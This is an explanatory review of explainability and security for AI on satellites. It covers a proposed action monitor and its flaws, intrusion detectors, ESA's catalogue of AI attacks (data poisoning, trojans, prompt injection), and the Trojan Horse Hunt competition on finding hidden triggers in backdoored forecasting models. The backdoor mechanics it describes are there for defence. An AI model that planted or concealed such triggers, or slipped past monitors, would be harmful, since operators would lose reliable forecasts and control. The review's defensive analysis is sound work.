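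Containment can therefore replace explanation when the aim is to keep a known quantity within a known limit. It can't show that the limits are complete or that the controller works well. For a spacecraft that can safely drift for a day, like InnoCube, containment may be enough to justify an experiment, but an operator who depends on the spacecraft's work will want to know more.

ECSS expects that better methods for explainability, robustness and verification will eventually allow some learned models to work without a cage. Explanations alone would be a poor reason to remove the cage. Formal proof is a better reason where it is possible. For example, STARS researchers and a Stanford team proved that a small network for two-dimensional docking would always dock without crashing.

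### Glass Box

*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes monitoring software that would check every action chosen by a satellite's AI before the satellite carried it out, and would provide an explanation for each decision. Its six "constitutional" rules require enough spare power, an acceptable temperature, a low risk of collision, a battery above 20%, a low risk of radiation errors, and sufficient confidence from the model. If an action passes all six, the software approves it. Otherwise, depending on how serious the failure is, the software either flags the action and substitutes a safe one, or blocks it.

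Seven further requirements cover behaviour over time. For instance, once the satellite enters safe mode, it must stay there until its recovery is confirmed. For every approved action, the software would also send the ground a score from 0 to 1 and a record of how the action performed on each rule.

The paper's worked example shows the idea's appeal and some of its problems. A satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow. Its solar panels produce 4.20 watts and its basic systems use 3.70. The AI proposes to analyse images for signs of wildfire, which would use another 0.52 watts. The satellite would then be 0.02 watts short, when the power rule requires 0.5 watts to spare. The software flags the action and delays it for six minutes.

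An operator could follow that reasoning easily, but the proposed solution doesn't work. Six minutes later, the satellite would be about three minutes into the shadow, with its panels producing nothing, not back in sunlight as Barma and colleagues say. They also expect the power to recover to more than 4.5 watts and say this would satisfy the rule comfortably, but the rule requires at least 4.72 watts: 3.70 for the satellite's basic systems, 0.52 for the analysis and 0.5 to spare.

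Another limitation is that some Glass Box rules check only current conditions, whereas the braking formula in STARS predicts whether the spacecraft can still stop. The battery rule would pass a battery at 21% just before half an hour of darkness. The power rule compares the load with the sunlight available now, even if the task will continue into the shadow. The temperature rule checks the satellite's current temperature without predicting how hot the proposed action would make it. Glass Box would need predictions similar to those in STARS for the satellite's battery and temperature.

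The explanation score adds almost no information. It is the sum of the weights of the rules that an action passes, and the weights total 1. An approved action has passed every rule, so it always scores 1. The rejected action in the example scores 0.70 because it fails the power rule, which has a weight of 0.30. The record of each rule and measurement is much more useful because it shows an operator which limit mattered and by how much. But it explains only why the software allowed an action, not why the AI proposed it.

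Barma and colleagues prove that the time needed to check an action grows in proportion to the number of rules and doesn't depend on the size of the AI model, but the proof counts only the final comparisons. To measure the model's confidence, the software has to run the model 20 times, which takes longer for a larger model. Barma and colleagues also assume that radiation damage to a model will lower its confidence, but a damaged model might be confidently wrong.

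Another requirement is that the satellite report any flagged anomaly within two orbits. This suits the satellite in the example, which contacts the ground once per orbit, but not the orbital data centres that Barma and colleagues say would operate for weeks without human oversight.

Glass Box is best read as a specification. Barma and colleagues state that their results consist of architecture and analysis, and that hardware measurements will follow in later papers. A useful first test would be to run the wildfire example in their simulator, which should reject the six-minute delay if it tracks the satellite's sunlight and power correctly.

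## Explanations in detecting attacks on satellites and on their models

A safety cage can stop a spacecraft from exceeding a physical limit, whoever sent the command. But attackers can do harm without exceeding one, for example by deleting images or switching off a radio. Intrusion detectors look for signs of such activity, and many are learned models. Operators need to know why a detector raised an alarm and whether someone has tampered with the detector.

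### What an intrusion detector watches

A detector at a ground station can examine traffic for many satellites at once, while one on board examines the satellite's own logs and activity, as Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib (2026) explain in *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats*, a review of small-satellite security.

Network traffic on the ground matters because attackers may not need to reach the satellite itself. In 2022, attackers broke into the ground systems that managed customers' terminals on Viasat's KA-SAT network and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe (Stein, Francia and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems*). A detector can also check for commands sent at an odd time or from an unexpected account.

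Radio measurements can reveal jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing, which imitates one. Clues include the signal's strength, error rate and Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by the satellite's motion). A spoofed signal from a ground transmitter may have the wrong Doppler shift.

Some attacks leave the radio link looking normal. In a demonstration on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT, researchers made the camera program load a malicious look-alike of a software library, so that the program delivered images they chose. Only a detector that checked files or activity on board would have had much chance of noticing the attack.

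Fayyaz and colleagues also describe a detector for CubeSats that monitors messages on the satellite's internal data network. One neural network examines the timing of the messages and another examines their contents. The F1 score was 99.6% for floods of messages but 87.7% for messages that an attacker had recorded and resent. The training data came from drones, so Fayyaz and colleagues warn that the detector may miss more attacks or raise more false alarms on a satellite.

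Even data from the right satellite go out of date as the satellite ages, so a detector may start to flag an old battery as suspicious.

The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises the government on space, already monitors telemetry on operational weather satellites with DARS, an anomaly detector that uses neural networks. Engineers can add rules to DARS without retraining it. The organisation is combining DARS with SPARTA, its catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, to detect intrusions on board. DARS has given operators early warning of irregular behaviour on real missions, but this does not show that it can detect attacks.

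### Attack, fault or solar storm?

In 1998 the US-German satellite ROSAT malfunctioned and turned its X-ray sensor towards the Sun, which permanently damaged it. Attackers had broken into NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which controlled the satellite. Whether they caused the malfunction is still open to debate, according to *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data* (2025).

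Space weather makes attacks harder to identify. In remarks that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted from Space.com, James Spann of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration says it can make systems shut down, lock up or send wrong information, just as a cyberattack can. Jensen, Stottler and Belardi describe how operators rule out hostile action, internal faults or outside forces until they reach an explanation.

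Suppose a satellite unexpectedly turns away from its target and its battery begins to drain. An operator might look for the following evidence.

| Where to look | Suggests an attack | Suggests a fault | Suggests space weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command records | A command that is not in the operator's plan | Only planned commands | Only planned commands |
| What happened first | A strange login, command or file change | Odd readings from one component | Memory errors or a build-up of electric charge |
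| Other satellites | Trouble on those with the same software or ground system | Usually no trouble | Trouble on those in similar orbits at the same time |

None of this is conclusive, because an attacker with a stolen account could add a command to the plan, and a design flaw could affect a whole fleet at once.

The right response depends on the cause. An operator might switch from a faulty wheel to a spare, but during an attack might first block the command link and replace its encryption keys. Restarting a computer is a common remedy for a radiation error, but after an attack it could erase the evidence. The Aerospace Corporation therefore says that onboard intrusion detection must work together with fault management, and that any automatic response should at least keep the spacecraft safe and operating.

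### What an explanation has to add

If a detector's explanation gives wheel speed the highest attribution, the operator learns what the detector reacted to but not why the speed changed. A malicious command, a worn bearing or a radiation error could each be the cause. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that Shapley values can't prove hostile intent in an investigation, because they measure a statistical relationship between the data and the model's output.

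A more useful report would read: "Wheel 2 sped up four seconds after a command that is not in today's plan. The computer recorded no memory errors, and the neighbouring satellites are normal." The operator can check each of these statements. The detector supplies only the wheel's speed, so software has to gather the rest from command records, computer logs and other spacecraft before it can write the report.

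*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) proposes a way to connect such evidence. Engineers start with the physical quantity named in an incident report. Software traces which program variables influenced it and which ones that quantity influenced. The software then follows the paths that were active during the failure and compares them with patterns typical of faults and attacks. On a satellite, this could trace the wheel's speed back to a bad sensor reading or an unexpected command.

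People still have to know what the patterns mean. In *Solar storms and cyberattacks can both cause blackouts*, Spann says that finding the root cause requires deep knowledge of the affected technology, and that space weather experts often don't understand commercial constellations well. An automatic report would have the same weakness if its developers didn't consult the satellite's engineers.

### High scores on simulated attacks

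*SpIDER* (2026) combines an intrusion detector with an explanation method and tests it on traffic from virtual machines that imitated a satellite network in low Earth orbit. The traffic contained only two attacks, both of which flood a network with messages.

The detector is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was 1 for each correct label and 0 for each mistake, so it behaved much like an ordinary classifier. All four models in the test, including a simple statistical one called naive Bayes, were at least 99.98% accurate, so the test was evidently too easy to show which was best. The same kind of detector was right only 76.7% of the time on a set of ordinary network traffic with more varied attacks.

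The results include the G-mean, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of normal traffic that raised no alarm. They don't include a separate false-alarm rate. If the G-mean treats all attacks as one group, a value of 99.98% means that at most about 0.04% of normal records raised an alarm.

*SpIDER* explains its detector with SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's performance over a whole dataset. The longest and shortest packet lengths mattered most, which seems reasonable because a flood may consist of many similar packets. But SAGE doesn't explain individual alarms, and the paper checked its ranking only against intuition. The detector might have learned a pattern specific to the software that generated the attacks. Testing it on floods from different software would help show this.

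Stein and colleagues used a more varied dataset, UNSW-IoTSAT, which combines real sensor measurements and radio communication from a testbed with simulated orbits. It covers jamming, spoofing, eavesdropping, floods, replayed messages and attacks that intercept communication between two parties. Their best model, a Transformer, examines eight consecutive observations and labels the last one. Its accuracy was 91.7%, and its F1 score was 85.6%, averaged equally over normal operation and the six attacks.

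Stein and colleagues also took more care to separate the training and test data, keeping all observations from each attack in one set or the other. Observations from the same attack resemble one another, so a model can score well by recognising an attack it has already seen. When they instead split the observations at random, the F1 score of a simpler version of the Transformer rose from 82.1% to 92.3%. *SpIDER* balanced the types of traffic in its tests but did not describe keeping records from each attack together, so its scores may be too high for the same reason.

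Stein and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate either, but their accuracy and results for each attack mean that at most about 1% of normal windows raised an alarm. Nearly all the mistakes confused one attack with another. For example, the model labelled about half of the floods as eavesdropping and 36% of the replayed messages as spoofing. An operator would know that something was wrong but might respond to the wrong attack.

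The study offers no explanation for individual alarms. But the researchers did train versions of the model with only some of the measurements, which shows where the useful information was:

| Measurements | Average F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Radio only | 82.4% |
| Hardware only | 9.4% |
| Orbit only | 7.0% |
| All three | 85.6% |

Always answering "normal" would score about 9.5%, so the hardware measurements were useless by themselves, which is expected because all six attacks target communications. This also suggests the model would probably miss an attack like the one on OPS-SAT's camera. The comparison shows what information the data contain, but not which measurements caused a particular alarm.

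Results on one satellite may not carry over to another. The Transformer scored 76.5% on the dataset's second satellite when trained on the first, and 90.1% on the first when trained on the second. Stein and colleagues caution that two satellites cannot represent a constellation of thousands. Datasets from real spacecraft mainly record operational anomalies and do not label attacks.

Research on ordinary networks has gone further in testing explanations. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) scores explanation methods for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and reliability, and compares their results with features that security analysts chose. Neither satellite study has an equivalent test, but both need one. *HiFi-XAI* argues that SHAP and LIME are untrustworthy when measurements are related, in network data as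 well as in telemetry.

### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the test windows in Stein and colleagues' study contained attacks, but attacks are rare in real operations. *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Systems with Missing Data* (2023) identified 72 attacks on space systems. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the cybersecurity company's industrial security team, puts the number recorded between 1957 and the early 2020s at slightly more than a hundred. Researchers disagree about whether to include jamming and similar interference, and some attacks surely went unrecorded, but normal operation is far more common by any count.

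Suppose a detector examines 100,000 time windows, of which 10 contain an attack. It detects 95% of attack windows and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal ones. That produces

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms
- 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alarms

Only 9.5 of about 109.5 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If half of the windows contained attacks, as in the test, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

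| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, detecting every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms matters far more, so an intrusion-detection study that leaves out the false-alarm rate omits the figure an operator most needs.

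The time an operator has to read each explanation depends on the size of the fleet. If each window lasts a minute, one satellite takes 69 days to produce 100,000 windows. Its operator would see fewer than two alarms a day and could study each one carefully. A fleet of 100 satellites would produce about 158 alarms a day. Investigating each day's alarms at ten minutes each would take 26 hours, including 24 hours on false alarms.

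A good explanation could reduce that work. If it let operators dismiss each false alarm in one minute, and they still spent ten on each real one, the daily total would fall to less than five hours. The explanation would have to begin with the most useful fact, such as "no matching command in the plan", with the charts available to anyone who needed them. Software could also combine alarms from neighbouring windows, since one event may set off many.

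But a faster explanation is dangerous if it is wrong. When nine out of ten alarms are false, operators come to expect harmless causes, so a plausible harmless explanation may be enough to make them dismiss a real attack.

Additional evidence is more valuable than another description of the same data. Suppose the software checks command records and finds an unexplained command for 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. If operators look first at the alarms with an unexplained command, they will have about 8.6 real alarms and 5 false ones, which raises the share of real alarms from 9% to 63%. They would need to review the remaining alarms later, because about one of those would be real. An attribution can help identify which records to check, but it can't raise the share of real alarms by itself.

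### ESA's nine AI security risks

Attackers can also target the detector itself. The European Space Agency's project on explainable and secure AI catalogued nine security risks, which Kotowski and colleagues classify by what an attacker needs access to and what the attack could harm. The satellite examples in the table below are illustrations.

| Risk | Access needed | Example in satellite operations |
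| --- | --- | --- |
| Data leakage | Model inputs | Someone questions a model until it reveals private training data |
| Data poisoning | Training data | False telemetry teaches a detector to accept a fault |
| Adversarial samples | Model inputs | Small changes to an image make a model miss a ship |
| Sponge samples | Model inputs | Unusually demanding inputs slow a model until its alarms come too late |
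| Model theft | Model inputs | Someone copies a model by recording its answers to many questions |
| Prompt injection | Model inputs | Instructions hidden in a report make a language model disclose information |
| Overreliance | Model predictions | An operator accepts a wrong forecast without checking it |
| Supply chain attack | Infrastructure | Someone tampers with software used to build a model |
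| Trojan horse attack | The model | A hidden pattern in telemetry makes a model give a false forecast |

*Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025), a public summary, links these risks to existing security guidance and suggests ways to reduce them.

The categories overlap. For example, an attacker might poison training data to hide a trojan in a model. Overreliance can cause harm without an attacker, and explanations can reduce it or make it worse, depending on whether they help people notice mistakes. Other risks need different protections, such as the structured inputs, monitoring and output filters that the project's tool for summarising mission reports uses to guard against prompt injection.

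### Comparing a model before and after retraining

Engineers have to retrain telemetry models as a spacecraft and its surroundings change, and an attacker could poison the model each time through the new data. The agency's tool for comparing forecasting models is meant to reveal such tampering.

The tool divides past telemetry into time windows and uses Shapley values to calculate how much each window contributed to the forecast. It gives the old and new models the same telemetry, so any difference in the attributions comes from the models.

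Suppose a model forecasts a battery's temperature from the previous three days of data. Before retraining, the three days account for 20%, 30% and 50% of the attribution. After retraining, they account for 70%, 10% and 20%, and the first day contains a short spike. Someone may have added similar spikes to the new training data, and the model may have learned to react to them.

In an example from Kotowski and colleagues, the old model relied on the normal parts of a signal, while the retrained one relied mainly on its peaks. They treat this shift as a sign of possible poisoning. But they had no real cases for deciding how large a change should cause concern, so the check's false-alarm rate is unknown.

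A legitimate change could look exactly the same. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński et al., 2025) mentions gradual drift, new command sequences and new mission phases. In the battery example, operators might have started a heating routine that causes a spike and warms the battery two days later. A model that failed to learn this pattern would make worse forecasts.

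To tell the difference, engineers can check when the spikes first appeared and whether planned commands account for them. They can also compare the training data with a protected copy of the original telemetry, or retrain without the suspicious data and see whether the attributions return to normal. Retraining can show which data are responsible, but not whether anyone altered them deliberately.

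The comparison may also miss a trojan. A poisoned model can behave almost exactly like a clean one until it receives its hidden trigger. If none of the telemetry in the comparison contains the trigger, the attributions may hardly change.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

One way around this problem is to search for the trigger itself. The agency organised a public competition to develop methods for this, the Trojan Horse Hunt, which ran from 29 May to 29 August 2025. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*.

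The organisers used 14 years of real telemetry from three channels of an ESA mission, averaged over ten-minute intervals. They first trained a clean forecasting model using N-HiTS, a type of neural network the agency is considering for operational use. The model has 12.7 million parameters and uses 400 readings, or nearly three days of telemetry, to forecast the next 400.

They then made 45 altered copies. For 44 of them, they added a particular pattern to a small part of the training data, equal to about one-thirtieth of the whole dataset. Each pattern was 75 readings long, or 12.5 hours. The altered model learned to repeat the pattern in its forecast whenever the pattern appeared in its input. If *X* is ordinary telemetry and *T* is the trigger, then

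*f*_poisoned(*X*) ≈ *f*_clean(*X*)

*f*_poisoned(*X* + *T*) ≈ *f*_clean(*X*) + *T*

The remaining copy had no trigger, which tested whether a method would find one where none existed.

Such a trojan could make a model predict an event that would not happen. The organisers warn that, in the worst case, it could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode. A false forecast could do this only if software or operators acted on it, so an independent check before any drastic response would reduce the danger.

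Competitors received the models and the clean telemetry but not the poisoned data. They knew the trigger's length and that the models would repeat it, and they had to work out its shape and size on each channel. The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range:

score = (1/*N*) Σ min(|*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ| / *R*, 1)

Here *yᵢ* is a true value, *ŷᵢ* is the competitor's estimate and *R* is the range of the true trigger, including zero. *N* is 225, from 75 readings on each of three channels. A perfect answer scores 0. If a trigger adds a constant 0.05 to one channel and nothing to the other two, a blank answer is off by *R* for a third of the values and right for the rest, so it scores 0.33.

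The 217 teams could see their scores on 15 models during the competition, and the other 30 decided the ranking.

| Entry | Final score |
| --- | --- |
| Blank answers for every model | 0.173 |
| Organisers' example method | 0.150 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

Half of the teams beat the blank entry, and about a third beat the organisers' method. The winner's average error was about a quarter of the blank entry's, and most of the reconstructed triggers looked very close to the originals.

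The winning method tested 35 simple shapes, such as waves and steps, to find the one that produced the strongest response and the one most similar to the shape itself, then adjusted that shape gradually. Because these models repeat their triggers, the response to a nearly correct estimate was often closer to the true trigger than the estimate itself, so the method could also use that response as its next estimate.

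This took 13 hours for all 45 models, or about 17 minutes each, which would be a reasonable delay before putting a retrained model into service. However, the competition was easier than a real investigation, because an engineer would not normally know the trigger's length, and a real trojan might respond much later or with a completely different pattern. The best methods found one complicated, random-looking trigger accurately, so they can do more than recognise simple shapes. But they need to run the model many times, and Kotowski and colleagues expect them to become much slower when the length and delay are unknown.

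All three leading teams correctly gave a blank answer for the model without a trigger, but the second-placed team did so by hand after its method repeatedly failed to settle on an answer.

The organisers had expected some leading teams to use explanation methods or compare the weights of clean and poisoned models. None of the seven teams whose methods they could examine did either. The organisers do not know whether other teams tried and failed, so the competition is not evidence for or against comparing attributions.

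A reconstructed trigger is a useful explanation. Much like a counterfactual, it is a change to the input that changes the forecast, and engineers can search for it in old telemetry and command records. They may find that it matches a legitimate new sequence of commands.

### Protecting the explanations

Explanations can mislead operators and give an attacker useful information about a detector. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026) warns that once explanations influence security decisions, the software that produces them becomes a target too. It argues that no automatic response should depend on an attribution unless that attribution is faithful to the model, resistant to manipulation and limited in what it reveals.

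Satellite operators should treat detailed explanations as sensitive. Engineers investigating an alarm may need every attribution, while a customer may only need to know that a service is down and when it should return. Engineers should also test whether small, harmless changes to telemetry produce very different explanations. They should protect the explanation software and its reference data as carefully as the detector.

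An explanation that makes an alarm seem harmless should never be enough to cancel it. Operators can compare the explanation with command records and measurements that do not pass through the same software. If an explanation matches no known threat, a person should examine the case. A satellite out of contact can't wait for that review, so it should respond automatically in a way that operators can reverse at the next pass, such as refusing non-essential commands for a limited time.

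## Accuracy against interpretability in security decisions

Many engineers assume that a more accurate model must be harder to interpret. They therefore expect to have to choose between, for example, two intrusion detectors: an opaque neural network that found more attacks in tests, and a short list of rules that anyone in the control room can follow.

### Accuracy of what, and readable by whom?

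Testing that assumption requires a definition of "accurate". If 10 of 100,000 time windows contain an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. A fairer comparison sets two detectors to the same false-alarm rate and counts the attacks each one finds. Operators care even more about how many attacks are stopped, which also depends on how people respond to the alarms.

The result also depends on how the test data are chosen. When Stein and colleagues split their satellite data at random instead of keeping each attack's observations together, one model's F1 score rose by ten points. A five-point lead for an opaque detector is therefore little evidence that it is more accurate if the interpretable detector was tested more strictly.

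Whether a model is readable depends on the reader. Naive Bayes, the simple statistical model in the *SpIDER* tests, adds up one piece of evidence per measurement. A data scientist can follow that easily, but an operator with four minutes left in a satellite pass may find 40 pieces of evidence no more useful than a score with no explanation.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a wheel's current or the number of failed logins in an hour. Rudin argues that when such data is well prepared, deep networks often perform no better than a short rule list or a weighted sum.

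Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records were messy, and some of the cable accounts dated from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved accuracy more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again than by changing algorithms. Its most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

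Another example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, had similar error rates on data from one Florida county.

To find a list like that, software can look for the model that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Three rules with an 8% error would score 0.11, which is better than the 0.15 for ten rules with a 5% error. Finding the best list can take a lot of computing, and deciding what counts as readable takes expert knowledge. Rudin accepts this extra effort for high-stakes decisions because the harm from a flawed model would outweigh it.

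Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. A black box also makes it hard to account for outside information. If an operator knows that engineers are testing an antenna today, they can easily discount a rule that reports a weak signal from it, but they can't tell how far to discount a black-box score of 0.9.

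### Many models can be almost equally good

One reason to expect that an accurate, readable model exists is that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If thousands of models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them may be simple enough to read.

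Small test sets make such ties common. A detector that finds 95% of attacks in the long run would typically find between 184 and 196 in a test of 200. If one detector finds 190 and another finds 187, the test gives little reason to prefer either.

This argument gives engineers a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one. It also shows that choosing by score alone is risky, because two detectors with equal scores may rely on different clues, such as packet length and command timing, and so disagree about the next attack. Engineers who can read both models can judge which clue is likely to remain useful.

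Rudin's examples come mostly from justice, medicine and energy, where few people are trying to evade the model. In security, an attacker who knows that an alarm sounds after five failed logins will stop at four. Rudin argues that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. That argument is more convincing for credit scores than for intrusion detection, where attackers can fake or avoid almost any clue with some effort. But keeping the rules secret from attackers doesn't require a black box, because operators can read a model without publishing it.

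### Where deep networks have led

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a deep network's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry.

Deep networks suit images because a single pixel reveals almost nothing about what the image shows. A ship appears as a pattern of thousands of pixels that can be anywhere in the image, at any angle and in any light, and nobody can write down the features that define it. Raw radio samples pose a similar problem, because a detector that recognises a transmitter from tiny distortions in its signal may need features that no engineer has identified.

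Telemetry is somewhere in between. Each channel has a meaning, but a fault may show up only in the shape of a signal over time. If engineers already know the pattern, they can often turn it into a meaningful feature for a simple model, as Cuéllar and colleagues did with frequency and waveform. A deep network is more likely to use a pattern nobody has described, although Rudin argues that an interpretable model might find it too if its designers gave it the right form.

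### Comparisons on satellite data

Recent satellite studies give Rudin some support. In the 2026 *SpIDER* tests, naive Bayes did about as well as the more complex models, so an operator facing only the two kinds of flood attack tested would have no reason to choose a neural network. The tests did not include subtler attacks, where a deep network would be most likely to help.

In the harder tests by Stein and colleagues, radio measurements alone did nearly as well as all the measurements together. A useful next test would give those radio measurements to a short rule list, keep each attack's observations together, and compare the rule list with their Transformer at the same false-alarm rate.

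The telemetry studies don't settle the question either. In the 2026 peephole tests, the autoencoder detected large artificial faults, many of which simple limits might also have caught. In ATHMoS, learned features reduced sensitivity to a known wheel fault.

None of these results shows or rules out a general trade-off for satellites. But they support the European space handbook's advice to start with a simple model, because a team that skips this step can't know how much accuracy its complex model adds.

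### What operators say they want

In *AI-based Spacecraft Operations and the Issue of Lacking Trust*, Hülsmann and Förstner (2023) surveyed space operations professionals in Germany and elsewhere in Europe to learn why people distrust AI-based space systems and which tools, guidelines or standards might help. They describe operators without AI experience who say they cannot understand or trust such systems because of their complexity and black-box behaviour. To address this distrust, they propose combining explainability with evidence about performance, robustness and testing.

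The survey was designed to explain distrust, so it is better evidence of operators' reasons than of how common those reasons are. It also can't show whether those operators would make better decisions with a model they trusted.

The US Space Force interviews involved fewer people and went into more detail. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with future users of MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes to track objects in orbit. The paper gives the number of interviewees as eight in its text but lists seven in its table. Their experience ranged from nine months to 40 years, and three of them were testing MACHINA's new features for its developers. In hour-long sessions, the researchers asked how people did their work, when they had to improvise and what they would need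 from an automated partner.

The interviews produced 22 requirements. Users wanted to know why MACHINA had chosen a schedule, and one asked for a preview because observations often failed for reasons users couldn't see. They would not let the software set priorities, since a person might have information the software lacked, such as news of a political event or a change in the commander's intentions. One operator also wanted a person to approve each schedule before it ran.

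Four of the participants drew their ideal screen on a whiteboard. It had a timeline of past and future observations, alerts for important misses, and details such as the weather at each telescope. Much of the rationale these users asked for was context like this, which software could show without revealing anything about the inside of a model.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* reports similar views from a survey of 25 people, most of whom had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions on Earth. They valued explainability highly and considered a human override essential, and none favoured fully autonomous decisions.

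### Trust and performance in experiments

People's stated trust in an AI assistant can be a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to diagnose spacecraft anomalies with an AI assistant of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person worked once with explanations and once without. Explanations raised both performance and trust. The assistant's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust, so people apparently trusted a poor assistant about as much as a good one. However, with only about ten people at each accuracy level, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in trust.

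*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that compared two kinds of explanation. One described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and the other gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did worse when the assistant was uncertain, but the detailed explanations helped most in those cases. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) also studies explanation types, in a task related to spaceflight.

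Explanations do harm when they make people accept a model's wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this over-reliance, and calls rejecting correct advice under-reliance. People rely on a model appropriately when they can tell which advice is correct and follow only that.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) found that security professionals relied too much on one kind of advice. Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested one of the company's products on 167 analysts, who each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's verdict with a short reason, and knew roughly how often the verdicts were right. Bono planted mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible but false reasons.

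| AI verdict | What the analysts did | With AI verdict and reason | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, correct | Confirmed the attack | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Wrongly agreed that a harmless email was malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | Cleared the email | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The other two are statistically significant. The last is alarming because a false reassurance nearly tripled the share of attacks that analysts missed. The trial doesn't show how much of this came from the verdict and how much from the reason, since the analysts saw both.

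Bono recommends letting the AI close the emails it classifies as harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it and could use the time better. This would save a lot of work, but it would also let through every attack the AI mislabelled as harmless. Analysts in the trial still caught more than half of those attacks.

Experiments on other tasks have found similar effects. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations improved people's understanding and trust, which partly accounted for their greater over-reliance. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a test in which people matched research papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text found it helpful, but they made worse decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that explanation style also measurably affected security decisions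 and workload.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest why results vary so much. They re-analysed 74 studies, comparing how people and AI performed together with how the better of the two performed alone. When people received explanations but no feedback on which answers had been right, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. It did 0.30 better when they received both, although that estimate is uncertain and the true difference could be zero. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain these results.

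If feedback is the reason, intrusion detection is a hard case, because operators seldom see a confirmed attack and may never learn what caused a suspicious event. Exercises with simulated attacks could supply the missing feedback if they include explanations that are convincing but wrong.

As far as their published descriptions show, none of these experiments tested working satellite operators. Professional analysts are a closer match than students, but sorting emails is very different from running a satellite. Expertise may also change the result. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, heatmap explanations reduced controllers' workload, especially among the less experienced, while some experienced controllers preferred the black box.

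### Two detectors and one team of analysts

How much accuracy is it worth giving up for alarms that people can understand? If a detector finds a share *d* of attacks and analysts confirm a share *c* of its true alarms, the share they catch is *d* × *c*. Take two invented detectors:

| | Opaque detector | Readable detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks the detector finds | 95% | 90% |
| True alarms that analysts confirm | 70% | 85% |
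| Attacks caught | 66.5% | 76.5% |

The readable detector finds fewer attacks, but the team using it catches more. In general, it comes out ahead if

*c*(readable) / *c*(opaque) > *d*(opaque) / *d*(readable)

The right-hand side is 95/90, or about 1.06. If analysts confirm 70% of the opaque detector's true alarms, they need to confirm more than 73.9% of the readable detector's true alarms. An increase of just under four percentage points in the confirmation rate would therefore make up for the five points lost in detection.

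The table's 15-point difference is generous to the readable detector, however. In Bono's trial, analysts confirmed 88% of attacks when they saw the AI's verdict and reason, and 82% when they saw neither. The trial didn't compare readable and opaque models, so this 6-point difference is only a rough guide. With those confirmation rates, the readable detector's team would catch 79.2% of attacks and the opaque detector's team 77.9%. If readability made no difference to the analysts, the opaque detector's team would catch more attacks.

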